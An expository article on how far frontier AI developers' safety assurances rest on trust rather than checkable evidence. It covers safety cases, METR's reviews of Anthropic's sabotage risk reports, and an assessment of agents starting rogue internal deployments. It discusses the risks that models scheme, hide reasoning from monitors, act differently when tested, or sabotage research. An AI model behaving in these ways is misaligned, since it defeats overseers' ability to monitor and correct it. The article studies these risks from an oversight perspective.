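# Safety assurances that rest on AI developers' character rather than verifiable evidence

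## What a safety assurance is and what it means to rest one on character

A safety assurance is any statement meant to give others grounds to believe that an AI system, or the company running it, is safe enough. The most important assurances come from frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the most capable level. These assurances rest partly on evidence that an outsider could check, and partly on trust that the company means well, knows its own systems, tells the truth and will keep its word.

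An assurance that rests on character is easy to confuse with one that rests on evidence. "The model failed our tests for dangerous biological knowledge" may be a finding, but a reader who cannot see the tests, or use the version of the model that the company tested, has only the company's word that the tests took place and had that result. Auditors use the term "representation" for a statement that a company makes about itself and others accept without a separate check.

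### The documents

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do about them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve such policies. Nine companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks without new protections, and nine state conditions under which they would hold back a release. The policies differ in how much they leave to the company's own judgement. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model above its "High" threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", while xAI lists metrics and procedures that it "may utilize".

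Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a voluntary framework, and the accompanying roadmap sets public goals rather than "hard commitments". Anthropic's reason is that the risk to society depends on what all developers do, and if one careful company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

A framework covers all of a company's most capable models, while a company publishes a system card with a single model to describe its tests and safeguards. A risk report assesses the risks a company's models pose. Anthropic publishes such reports under its framework and writes that they should explain how capabilities, threats and protections fit together, and arrive at an overall level of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses misalignment (roughly, models acting on aims their developers did not intend) in eight numbered claims,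 several with numbered subclaims. This layout resembles that of a safety case, the most demanding of these documents.

### Inside a safety case

In a safety case, the people responsible for a system argue step by step that it is safe enough for a particular use, and give the evidence behind their reasoning. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and it later spread to aerospace, cars and healthcare. A safety case differs from a file of test results in its burden of proof. The reader starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the author has to persuade her that it is safe enough.

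*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Suppose a company wants to release a model and must show that criminals could not use it to mount serious cyberattacks. The small case below combines the first paper's sketch with a cyber-misuse template that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses as its example.

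- **Scope.** Anyone with a free account can use the model through the company's servers. An AI assistant watches for misuse and alerts staff. The case allows for one year of expected improvement in what users can get out of the model; after that the company must write a new one.
- **Objective.** Releasing the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
- **Argument.** The model is not capable enough to matter. It would give attackers no real help with conventional attacks, even with its safeguards switched off, and it poses no risk of novel attacks.
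- **Evidence.** A report on the company's tests, with methods, results and the script that runs them; a report by outside red-teamers, people who try to make the system do harm; a record of the experts who helped to choose the red lines; and a forecast of how far later improvements could raise the model's abilities.

Buhl and colleagues illustrate "unacceptable" risk with a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. No one can observe a rate that low by testing a new product, so early safety cases will use stand-ins such as capability thresholds, as Buhl and colleagues accept. Someone, usually an employee of the developer, then has to judge that a model below the threshold also keeps the risk below the unacceptable level.

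An argument that the model cannot do the harm is called an inability argument. Buhl and colleagues expected these arguments to stop working as models improved. Developers would then have to argue that controls prevent the harm, that the model can do harm but reliably does not, or that other AI systems have judged it safe. The literature calls the second a "trustworthiness" argument, but it concerns the model's conduct, not the company's. Anthropic's 2026 report already makes little use of inability arguments. Of its eight claims about misalignment, only one, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is mainly about what they cannot do. Most of the others concern how the models tend to behave, or how likely Anthropic's precautions are to contain the harm. Unlike a limit on a model's ability, which holds whoever owns the model, monitoring works only for as long as the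 company runs it properly.

The developer writes a safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and decision-makers such as a board or a regulator act on it. According to Buhl and colleagues, the reviewer checks that the subclaims together establish the conclusion and verifies selected evidence, for instance by rerunning some of the tests. In nuclear power, the regulator must approve the case before it grants a licence. For AI companies working without such a regulator, Buhl and colleagues propose that one team write the case, another review it, and senior managers decide. Outsiders then have to trust the review as well as the case. Anthropic writes in its framework that third parties would ideally decide which developers' arguments are adequate.

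Car makers have a standard, ISO 26262, that ties the amount of assurance work to the level of risk. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier developers have no such standard and must decide for themselves how much assurance work is enough. They also analysed a fragment of the cyber case with seven components, all of which must hold, and assumed the components were independent. On that assumption, a reader must be about 99.3 per cent confident in each component to be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, because 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95.

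The same arithmetic applies when part of a case rests on trust. Suppose two of the seven components rest on the company's word, and a cautious outsider gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Even if the other five were certain, her confidence in the whole case could not exceed 81 per cent, and no amount of further testing on those five would raise that limit. Barrett and colleagues add that a case might do better where several separate arguments support the same claim. That would help here too, provided the arguments did not all depend on the company's word.

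### What character has to support

Character here means four qualities of a company and its leaders. Goodwill is caring about the safety of outsiders, including when that requires sacrifice. Competence is the ability to build and test systems safely and to know what state they are in. Candour is telling outsiders what matters to them, including what is unwelcome. Constancy is keeping to stated intentions when circumstances and incentives change.

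The cyber case depends on each of them at some point. It depends on goodwill before any testing starts, when the company decides which harms to count and where to set the red lines. A company that cared little about outsiders could consult its experts, ignore their advice, and set the line just above its own model's score.

Test results are reliable only if the developer is competent at testing. Finding out what a model can do takes skill, and an unskilled tester gets low scores that look the same as a harmless model's. METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks state an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate the model. Barrett and colleagues think developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. Without presuming bad faith, they want outside challengers whose explicit task is to find flaws in the case.

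The reader has to rely on the company's candour to believe that the report is complete, meaning that the company ran no other tests with worse results and released the same version it tested. The reader has to rely on the company's constancy for everything in the scope that lies in the future. The misuse monitor must still be running next spring, and the company must write a new case when the year's allowance is used up, even if a rival is about to release something better.

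A company can fail in one of these without failing in the others. An honest developer may be wrong about its model. A skilled and honest developer may publish an accurate safety case in January and quietly cut the monitoring team in June.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

It is possible to depend on someone without trusting them. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting people means relying on their good will towards oneself, whereas merely relying on them means counting on their habits, fears or interests. Kant's neighbours, for example, set their day by his regular habits. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. In an example closer to the case of AI developers, customers may rely on a shopkeeper to guard his shelves after a poisoning scare because he cares about his profits.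 They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least, Baier adds, so long as this does not get in the way of his profits.

People rely on an AI company's self-interest when they expect it to guard against a disaster because the disaster would ruin it. But they are trusting the company if they expect it to publish an embarrassing result that nobody else would have discovered. There are therefore two ways to reduce how much depends on a company's character. One is to supply evidence that outsiders can check, and the other is to give even a company without good will a reason to behave well.

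The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry sets out the main objections to Baier's account: we seem to trust strangers without presuming that they wish us well, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Some writers leave out motives and treat trust as a judgement that the risk of relying on someone is low. Russell Hardin kept a motive, but it was self-interest rather than good will. On his account, trustworthy people look after our interests because they want the relationship to continue.

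Hardin's version is tempting for companies, which do want to keep their customers and their good name. The encyclopedia's objection is that a person with such a motive can ignore any interest of ours whose neglect we would never notice. A developer that wants to keep the public's confidence has reason to prevent the failures the public would hear about, but people need a safety assurance for the others. Motives matter to outsiders because they affect what a developer does when nobody is watching, and this seems to me the best reason for keeping goodwill on the list, whatever the right definition of trust is.

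Trust is also distinct from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, trustworthiness is a property of whoever is trusted, and either can exist without the other. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complained that public debate dwells on trust, which pollsters can measure cheaply, and neglects trustworthiness, which is hard to establish because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. She compared relying on trust polls to claiming that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. A poll showing that most users trust a developer is therefore no evidence that the developer is trustworthy.

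O'Neill asks us to judge particular claims and commitments on evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation in the matter at hand. Those four correspond closely to candour, competence, constancy and goodwill. The restriction to the matter at hand is important. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she mentions competent and honest friends whom she would not trust to post a letter, because they forget. Similarly, a company might deserve to be believed about its test scores but not about its plans for next year.

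### Imagining a worse company

Readers can test how much of an assurance rests on character by imagining that a careless or dishonest company wrote the same documents and asking which claims they would still have reason to believe. An honest company can make claims that fail this test, and many true claims do. The test is useful because good and bad companies can publish the same sentences, and readers need to know which ones would be informative from either.

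If a company publishes the code for an in-house test and outsiders can use the model, they can run the code and compare scores, which makes a false score risky to publish. In the cyber case, though, the company claims that the model would not help attackers even with its safeguards off, and ordinary users never have access to the model in that state. Only people to whom the company gives special access can use the published code to check the claim. The code also doesn't show that the test was a good one.

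An in-house test provides very little evidence if outsiders can't see the code. The imagined company might have asked easy questions or stopped at the first convenient result. Its dated public statement still provides some evidence, because a leak or a later investigation could contradict it, which gives a cautious company some reason not to lie.

How much assurance an outside test adds depends on who controls the report. If a developer can secretly block publication, a dishonest company could commission five tests and publish only the flattering report. Even if the testers were all honest, readers would see only what the company selected. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was done under better terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended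 significantly on the missing material. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The arrangement therefore let through at least one unwelcome judgement. One proposed scale, the AI Assurance Levels, ranks audits by how little the auditor takes on trust.

A promise backed by a penalty passes the test in a different way. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. If a breach leads to a fine, even a company that cares nothing for outsiders has a motive to comply, and outsiders can rely, in Baier's sense, on that motive. How far they can rely on it depends on whether anyone would detect the breach and whether the fine exceeds the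 gain. The developer also writes the framework, so the imagined company would promise little, or revise the promise before breaking it.

A good track record is the hardest of these to classify. O'Neill holds that examples of trustworthy action could not, even in principle, demonstrate that someone is generally trustworthy. A careless company may have a clean record because it was lucky, or a dishonest one because it hid its failures. Outsiders can still confirm parts of the record, such as that a company delayed a release or published a finding against itself. But it is hard to infer from this how the company will act when its models are more capable and more money is at stake. Anthropic makes a related argument about its models when it claims that experience with earlier ones makes hidden, severe misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The argument is reasonable as one of four supporting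 claims, which include one from an assessment of the models themselves. Alone it would be weak, because the new models may differ from the old in the respect that matters.

Few safety claims rest entirely on evidence or entirely on the developer's character, and the balance often depends on how much access outsiders have. A claim can also be verifiable without having been verified. If a company publishes a script for checking its claim and nobody runs it, the claim's value to the reader depends on how likely the company thinks it is that somebody will.

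### Organisations inside the safety case

A safety case can still include the company itself. In an early statement of the idea in 2024, Buhl and colleagues foresaw that developers might argue from "good governance" as capabilities advanced, and they listed internal governance structures and plans for handling incidents as possible evidence. Such an argument openly makes character part of the case, but whether it also adds evidence depends on what the company shows. The imagined company could produce the same organisation chart with a safety committee on it. Minutes recording that the committee stopped a release would be harder to fake if an auditor had matched them against other records.

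Feakins and his co-authors, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, want safety assurances to cover the organisation in more detail. They object to a suggestion in the AI literature that arguments from organisational and training culture matter only for systems of low capability. They think it could be argued instead that the more capable and opaque a system is, the more its safety may depend on the organisation around it.

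This is part of a broader complaint from Feakins and colleagues that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power, but leave out much of what made them useful there. In those industries, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Safety cases for AI mostly concern the moment of release, and amount to saying that the developer looked for problems and found none. Feakins and colleagues reply that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that tests such as those for bird strikes are one step among many.

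They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. The cyber template, for example, attaches evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. A case built this way can turn into what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

The criticism of timing is a little hard on Buhl and colleagues, who described the safety case as a living document to maintain across a system's life and warned that cases can give false assurance. But it seems to describe fairly where most of the effort has gone. The York researchers' own example, which covers deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, sets out controls during development, at release and afterwards. It is a template with "X%" in place of results, so it shows how a better argument would be structured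 but doesn't show that any developer could complete it.

People can probe a released model for themselves, but they cannot see the developer's records of which data it filtered out before training, which alternatives it rejected, or which hazards its staff logged and when. The proposed through-life safety case would rely much more on those records. It would probably be a better guide to whether the system is safe, but readers would have to take more of it on the developer's word unless the developer opened the records to someone independent.

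## How much of today's AI safety assurance is taken on the developer's word

Nobody appears to have published a census of AI safety cases, so the share of their claims that outsiders have checked is unknown. The nearest thing to a count is the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert assessment written for governments. Its November 2025 update describes the adoption of safety cases as "limited" and "inconsistent", though several leading developers now refer to them in their safety frameworks. In the next edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and note that most efforts to manage risk remain voluntary.

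Nobody can therefore say what percentage of today's assurance rests on the developer's word. But several scores measure what companies disclose, and outside reviewers have gone through a few company documents claim by claim.

### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were most secretive about the data and computing power they used for training. Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. The new edition made several indicators stricter, according to the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Its 13 companies also include some, such as DeepSeek and xAI, that the index had never scored before. Meta was in both editions and dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency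 in AI Is on the Decline*, but that drop combines a change in Meta's openness with the change in scoring.

Stanford HAI concludes that a company's openness depends mainly on how much the company chooses to prioritize it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. If so, outsiders can check a developer only when it chooses to give them the means. A transparency score also measures how much a developer discloses, without establishing whether the disclosures are true. For example, a developer can publish a figure for its training compute that no outsider could confirm.

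The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades conduct as well as disclosure. Seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4.0), ahead of OpenAI (C, 2.28) and Google DeepMind (C, 2.01). Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For sharing information, Anthropic got a B+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, but no company got more than a D+ for "existential safety", which concerns the control of very advanced systems.

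The experts set their own weights and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot reconstruct a score. Some of the evidence came from a survey that companies filled in about themselves, so it also rests on their word. The institute also says it wants to put reputational pressure on companies. The 0.27-point difference between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is probably not informative, though the gap between the top three companies and the bottom three probably is.

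Neither index measures how often outsiders are allowed to check a claim and publish what they find. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) comes closer, because it scores 12 companies' written commitments. Scores for openness about test results ranged from 0 to 77 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, for commitments that include public summaries and reports to government bodies. OpenAI and Microsoft scored 64 per cent. Google DeepMind scored 43 per cent because it aims to inform the authorities in some circumstances but does not commit to publishing results. All 12 companies scored zero on letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. The zeros show that the companies' policies do not rule out suppression, but not that the companies suppress reports.

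### One risk report, claim by claim

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage, meaning act on its own and against its developer's intentions in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". The company's policy did not yet require such a report, and Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, describe the exercise as practice for more capable models. They called it a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because it sets out the existing level of risk and does not claim to meet a level fixed in advance. Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people.

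This is a favourable example, because Anthropic had its own stress-testing team and METR review the report, and published both reviews. Developers published much less to support other assurances that year. Google DeepMind, for instance, said it had safeguards against biological misuse of its most powerful model but released almost no information about them, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch. Anthropic attracts detailed criticism partly because it has published so much.

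The table takes six of Anthropic's main claims, in shortened form.

| Claim | Support that Anthropic gave | Who could check it | What the rest depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work | Published test results, informal internal testing, similar weaknesses in earlier models | Anyone with access to the model, in part; METR had its own measurements | Competence at drawing out the model's full ability |
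| On complex tasks, Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks | Three tests of sabotage skills, plus the weaknesses above | Outside researchers could run similar tests, but only Anthropic had the training records | Competence in keeping track of its own training, and candour about it |
| Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations | An audit with over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human probing | Outsiders could probe the released model; METR saw sample data from the audit | Competence at finding rare or hidden misbehaviour; candour about the findings |
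| Anthropic would probably notice if the model made many attempts at sabotage | Descriptions of automatic monitoring, code review and staff reporting | Anthropic; METR saw some evidence of the monitors' accuracy | Competence, and constancy in keeping the monitoring going |
| Opus 4 is similar enough to earlier models for experience with them to count | Experience of past releases; estimates of training compute, which Anthropic redacted | METR read the estimates but could not verify them | Candour, and competence at making the estimates |
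| Sabotage risk is low along each of nine routes to catastrophe, and so low overall | A written argument for each route | Any reader could judge the list; only people who knew Anthropic's precautions could judge how hard each route would be | Goodwill in choosing which dangers to count; candour about the precautions |

Anthropic offers some evidence for every claim in the table, though outsiders could check the released model's behaviour far more easily than its training or Anthropic's internal precautions. The claims also depend on one another. If Opus 4 could hide its reasoning, the audit and the monitoring would both provide less assurance. Anthropic acknowledges that weakening any one of the main supports for its argument could substantially raise the risk.

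Anthropic also admitted that it lacked high confidence that it had drawn out the model's full skill in the sabotage tests, thought it had probably missed or misstated significant traits in the audit, and did not regard any single monitoring measure as strong. This is some evidence of candour, though a company could also concede small points to make its large claims more believable.

### What METR checked and what it accepted

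METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) supports Anthropic's overall conclusion. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from the audit, and the evidence behind Anthropic's earlier decision that Opus 4 fell below a key capability threshold. It found the redactions small and reasonable, and could say so publicly. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic revised its report in response.

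METR fully agreed with the first claim in the table and "mostly" agreed with the next two. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that it never wrote down, which Anthropic's tests might not expose. METR still thought this much hidden reasoning was unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

METR used an "assurance checklist" for facts it could not test. It asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability, that the model had not been seen deliberately failing tests at any stage of training, and that METR had received all the information essential to judging the model's dangerous capabilities. An outsider could verify very little of this by using the model. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

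METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had managed to interview one employee, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. The method is good, but one interview is a very small sample.

One of the checklist answers turned out to be doubtful. Models such as Opus 4 write out a chain of thought before they act, and monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. If developers penalise a model in training for reasoning that looks bad, it may learn to leave such reasoning out, leaving monitors less to find. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this sort on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure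 may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic blames internal miscommunications and says working with METR sped up some changes in how it trains its models.

Nothing in this episode suggests dishonesty. Anthropic corrected its answer and disclosed the correction. But the company had been mistaken about its own system, and outsiders could hardly have found the mistake by testing the model. It came to light because METR asked a second question. Asking again did not resolve every matter. For example, Anthropic supplied more detail about its estimates of training compute, but METR could not directly verify them. METR also reported Anthropic's statement that no whistleblower had come forward about breaches of its policy related to sabotage, which METR had no obvious way to confirm.

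When METR announced the review, it said that it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith for many claims, and that its current practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. A dishonest company might therefore have obtained the same verdict. The review is good evidence that Anthropic's reasoning is coherent and supported by the evidence METR saw, but weaker evidence that METR saw everything relevant.

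Google DeepMind has also let outsiders review a safety case in which it argues that a model is incapable of scheming, or secretly working against its developers. The reviewers' recommendations in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) would reduce how much rests on the developer's word. They want developers to acknowledge material that they cannot publish, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access. In the strongest form of review, those reviewers would also run their own evaluations. Anthropic gave METR most of this disclosure and access in 2025, but METR's only independent evidence was measurements it had made for other purposes.

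### How the reviews changed in 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March, covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it was less satisfied with the argument. In 2025 it had agreed without qualification that each of nine routes to catastrophe contributed little risk, whereas in 2026 it only "mostly" agreed about three of eight. Anthropic also claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its assessment. METR marked its own view of this claim as "Uncertain" and was concerned that the model might recognise tests and behave differently in them.

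METR also objected to how Anthropic had set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 employees, so its claim about what the model could do depended on what they were willing to tell their employer. At first, three of them said that Opus 4.6 was likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and two said that this was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them, which left no one who believed it could happen in that time. The five may have misunderstood the question, but METR pointed out that the follow-up might have put pressure on them, and that METR could not tell how much without a fuller account.

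METR put more than two dozen questions to Anthropic and dropped some objections because of the private answers. In one case, Anthropic had withheld a test score, saying it had not got the model's best performance. METR withdrew its complaint after Anthropic privately confirmed that the score was low, so readers of the review are relying on METR's report of what Anthropic told it. In another case, Anthropic disclosed that its experiments with a test of covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at the task than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors.

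METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anyone can observe this kind of evidence, but a company doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a model. The terms of the review were also weaker than its tone suggests, because Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, which METR hopes to remove from future agreements. Anthropic did not use the veto, and its comments before publication led METR to reword one minor point.

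In May, METR published its review of a different argument, the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on models automating research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. A staff survey again provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and Anthropic had wrongly counted one missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

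METR thus reached a similar conclusion in all three reviews, but for different reasons. In October 2025 it found Anthropic's evidence sufficient, while by May 2026 it was relying on evidence that Anthropic had not supplied. This is encouraging insofar as METR no longer had to depend on the company for the conclusion. But the outside evidence existed because the model was already in use, and the review covered only that model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that neither the report nor the review applies to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model.

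### A report on four companies

Companies also use AI agents internally, where the public can't judge them from experience. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop them.

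Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and METR ran its own evaluations on them. The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving. METR combined this with tests of public models, system cards, other published work and a red-teaming exercise at Anthropic. Its findings therefore probably depend least on the companies' word when they concern what the agents could do, and most when they concern whether a company would catch them, at least where no red team had tested this.

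METR and the companies shared control over disclosure. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that required it to submit certain reports for approval. The arrangement also went further than any of the 12 safety frameworks had promised.

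Until a company had approved its disclosures, it could still leave the exercise without any public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. METR candidly explains that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Readers therefore have reason to treat the published findings as the minimum METR would have said if it had a legal right of access.

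### Whether stronger safety cases are on the way

Outsiders would need less trust if developers could prove to a sceptic that their systems are safe. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that developers are unlikely to manage this in time. By a high-assurance safety case he means an auditable one showing that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, with a total risk of perhaps less than 0.25 per cent over the company's lifetime. If a frontier company builds AI within four years that outperforms top human experts at virtually all remote work, Greenblatt gives such companies less than a 20 per cent chance of making high-assurance cases for it.

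His argument begins with the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could run the model without any safeguards. Greenblatt thinks a high-assurance case would need security that could withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and that no company is likely to achieve this in four years, particularly without a crippling loss of productivity. What four companies had published by late summer 2025 supports him. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, only Anthropic said it wanted to protect future models against states, and it did not seem on track to do so in time. Its existing standard did not cover theft by insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the weights. Google DeepMind claimed a much lower level of security, OpenAI published nothing substantive, and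 xAI claimed to be safe from non-state thieves without offering any justification. Companies have a fair reason to keep the details of their security secret, but outsiders then have to take their word for it.

Scheming is the other technical obstacle. Even if every available kind of evidence turned out well, which Greenblatt thinks might be 15 per cent likely, he would still put the chance that the model was scheming at around 3 per cent. To bring the risk down to 0.25 per cent, he would need further evidence that was 13 times more likely in a safe situation than in an unsafe one. Monitoring and containing the model might reduce the risk tenfold, but he thinks there is perhaps a 40 per cent chance that the company couldn't do this without becoming uncompetitive.

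Anthropic's reports since then fit this part of the argument fairly well. In 2025, Anthropic gave no figure for sabotage risk because it did not think the routes to catastrophe were understood well enough for its staff to agree on one. It expected that models in the relatively near future might be able to subvert many of its tests, and by March 2026 METR was already unsure whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals. But these models fell well short of the systems Greenblatt has in mind, and METR agreed that they posed little risk. The reports show that scheming was hard to rule out at that level of capability, but not how much better the methods will be when the stakes are higher.

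Companies might hope that AI itself will do much of the missing safety research. Greenblatt optimistically allows for the equivalent of six extra years of work, but five would come from systems that speed up research tenfold, and the company would first have to show that these systems were not sabotaging the research. METR found that internal agents plausibly had a motive for rogue deployments, as well as the means and opportunity for small ones, which suggests that ruling out sabotage is already difficult.

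Greenblatt also expects that no company would stop on its own because it lacked a safety case. He thinks a comparatively responsible company probably shouldn't, since it could use its models to reduce the risks that other developers create. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally by June 2026, which is consistent with his expectation.

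His standard is demanding. Greenblatt accepts that a case for a 5 per cent risk would be more feasible, although he thinks it would probably need the same level of security. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also made real progress in openness by letting outsiders criticise their structured arguments about misalignment. However, Google DeepMind's is an inability argument, which will hold only while its models lack the relevant capabilities. In Anthropic's, Bowman and colleagues were careful not to claim that they had brought risk below a set limit. Neither document is yet the kind of case that Greenblatt thinks companies will fail to make.

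Greenblatt points out that a company could have an 80 per cent chance of being safe and no way of knowing whether it actually was. Outsiders would then have to rely on their opinion of the company, as he does himself. He thinks it is on balance good for Anthropic to have more power, provided that its leaders are fairly thoughtful and represent their views and goals fairly faithfully. He bases that belief partly on the impressions of people he trusts who have dealt with them personally, and says it is very reasonable for others to be more sceptical.

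## Promises about what a developer will do later

A reader who accepts everything in a risk report about a company's current models still has to guess what the company will do with its next model, because no auditor can inspect future conduct. But outsiders can ask what kind of promise the company made, who decides whether the company has kept it, and what the company would lose by breaking it.

### Kinds of commitment

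| Kind | Example | What breaking it costs the company |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | A published goal to build a better testing system by a certain date | Embarrassment, if anyone is keeping track |
| Revisable policy | A safety framework that the board can amend | Credibility, if the company breaks a rule still in force; less if it amends the rule first |
| Conditional commitment | A pledge to pause if a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready | Credibility, but only if someone can show that the condition was met |
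| Binding commitment | A contract, or a law that makes a company follow its own framework | Damages, a fine or a court order, if someone detects the breach and can enforce the promise |

These kinds of promises overlap in practice. Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause was a conditional commitment inside a revisable policy, so the company could avoid pausing either by judging that the condition did not hold or by changing the policy first.

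Under the current rules for revising Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, and the company publishes the new text with a log of the differences. These steps make it difficult for Anthropic to weaken its commitments unnoticed, but nobody outside the company can veto a change.

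### The pledge to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's best-known promise, made in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), was to pause the scaling of its models, delay their release, or both if it became able to build more capable models before it could meet the safety requirements for their level. The policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections for models with more dangerous abilities, and placed the models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 measures to be "difficult, binding constraints".

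In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not count other companies' language models as part of the background risk when judging how much risk a model added. It reasoned that a catastrophic risk from a rival's model would not make the same risk acceptable from its own. Its stated aim was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls the company's commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own policy. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, published an essay called "RSPs are pauses done right". Outside the company, GovAI also took the promise at face value, writing in its later account of the policy that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place.

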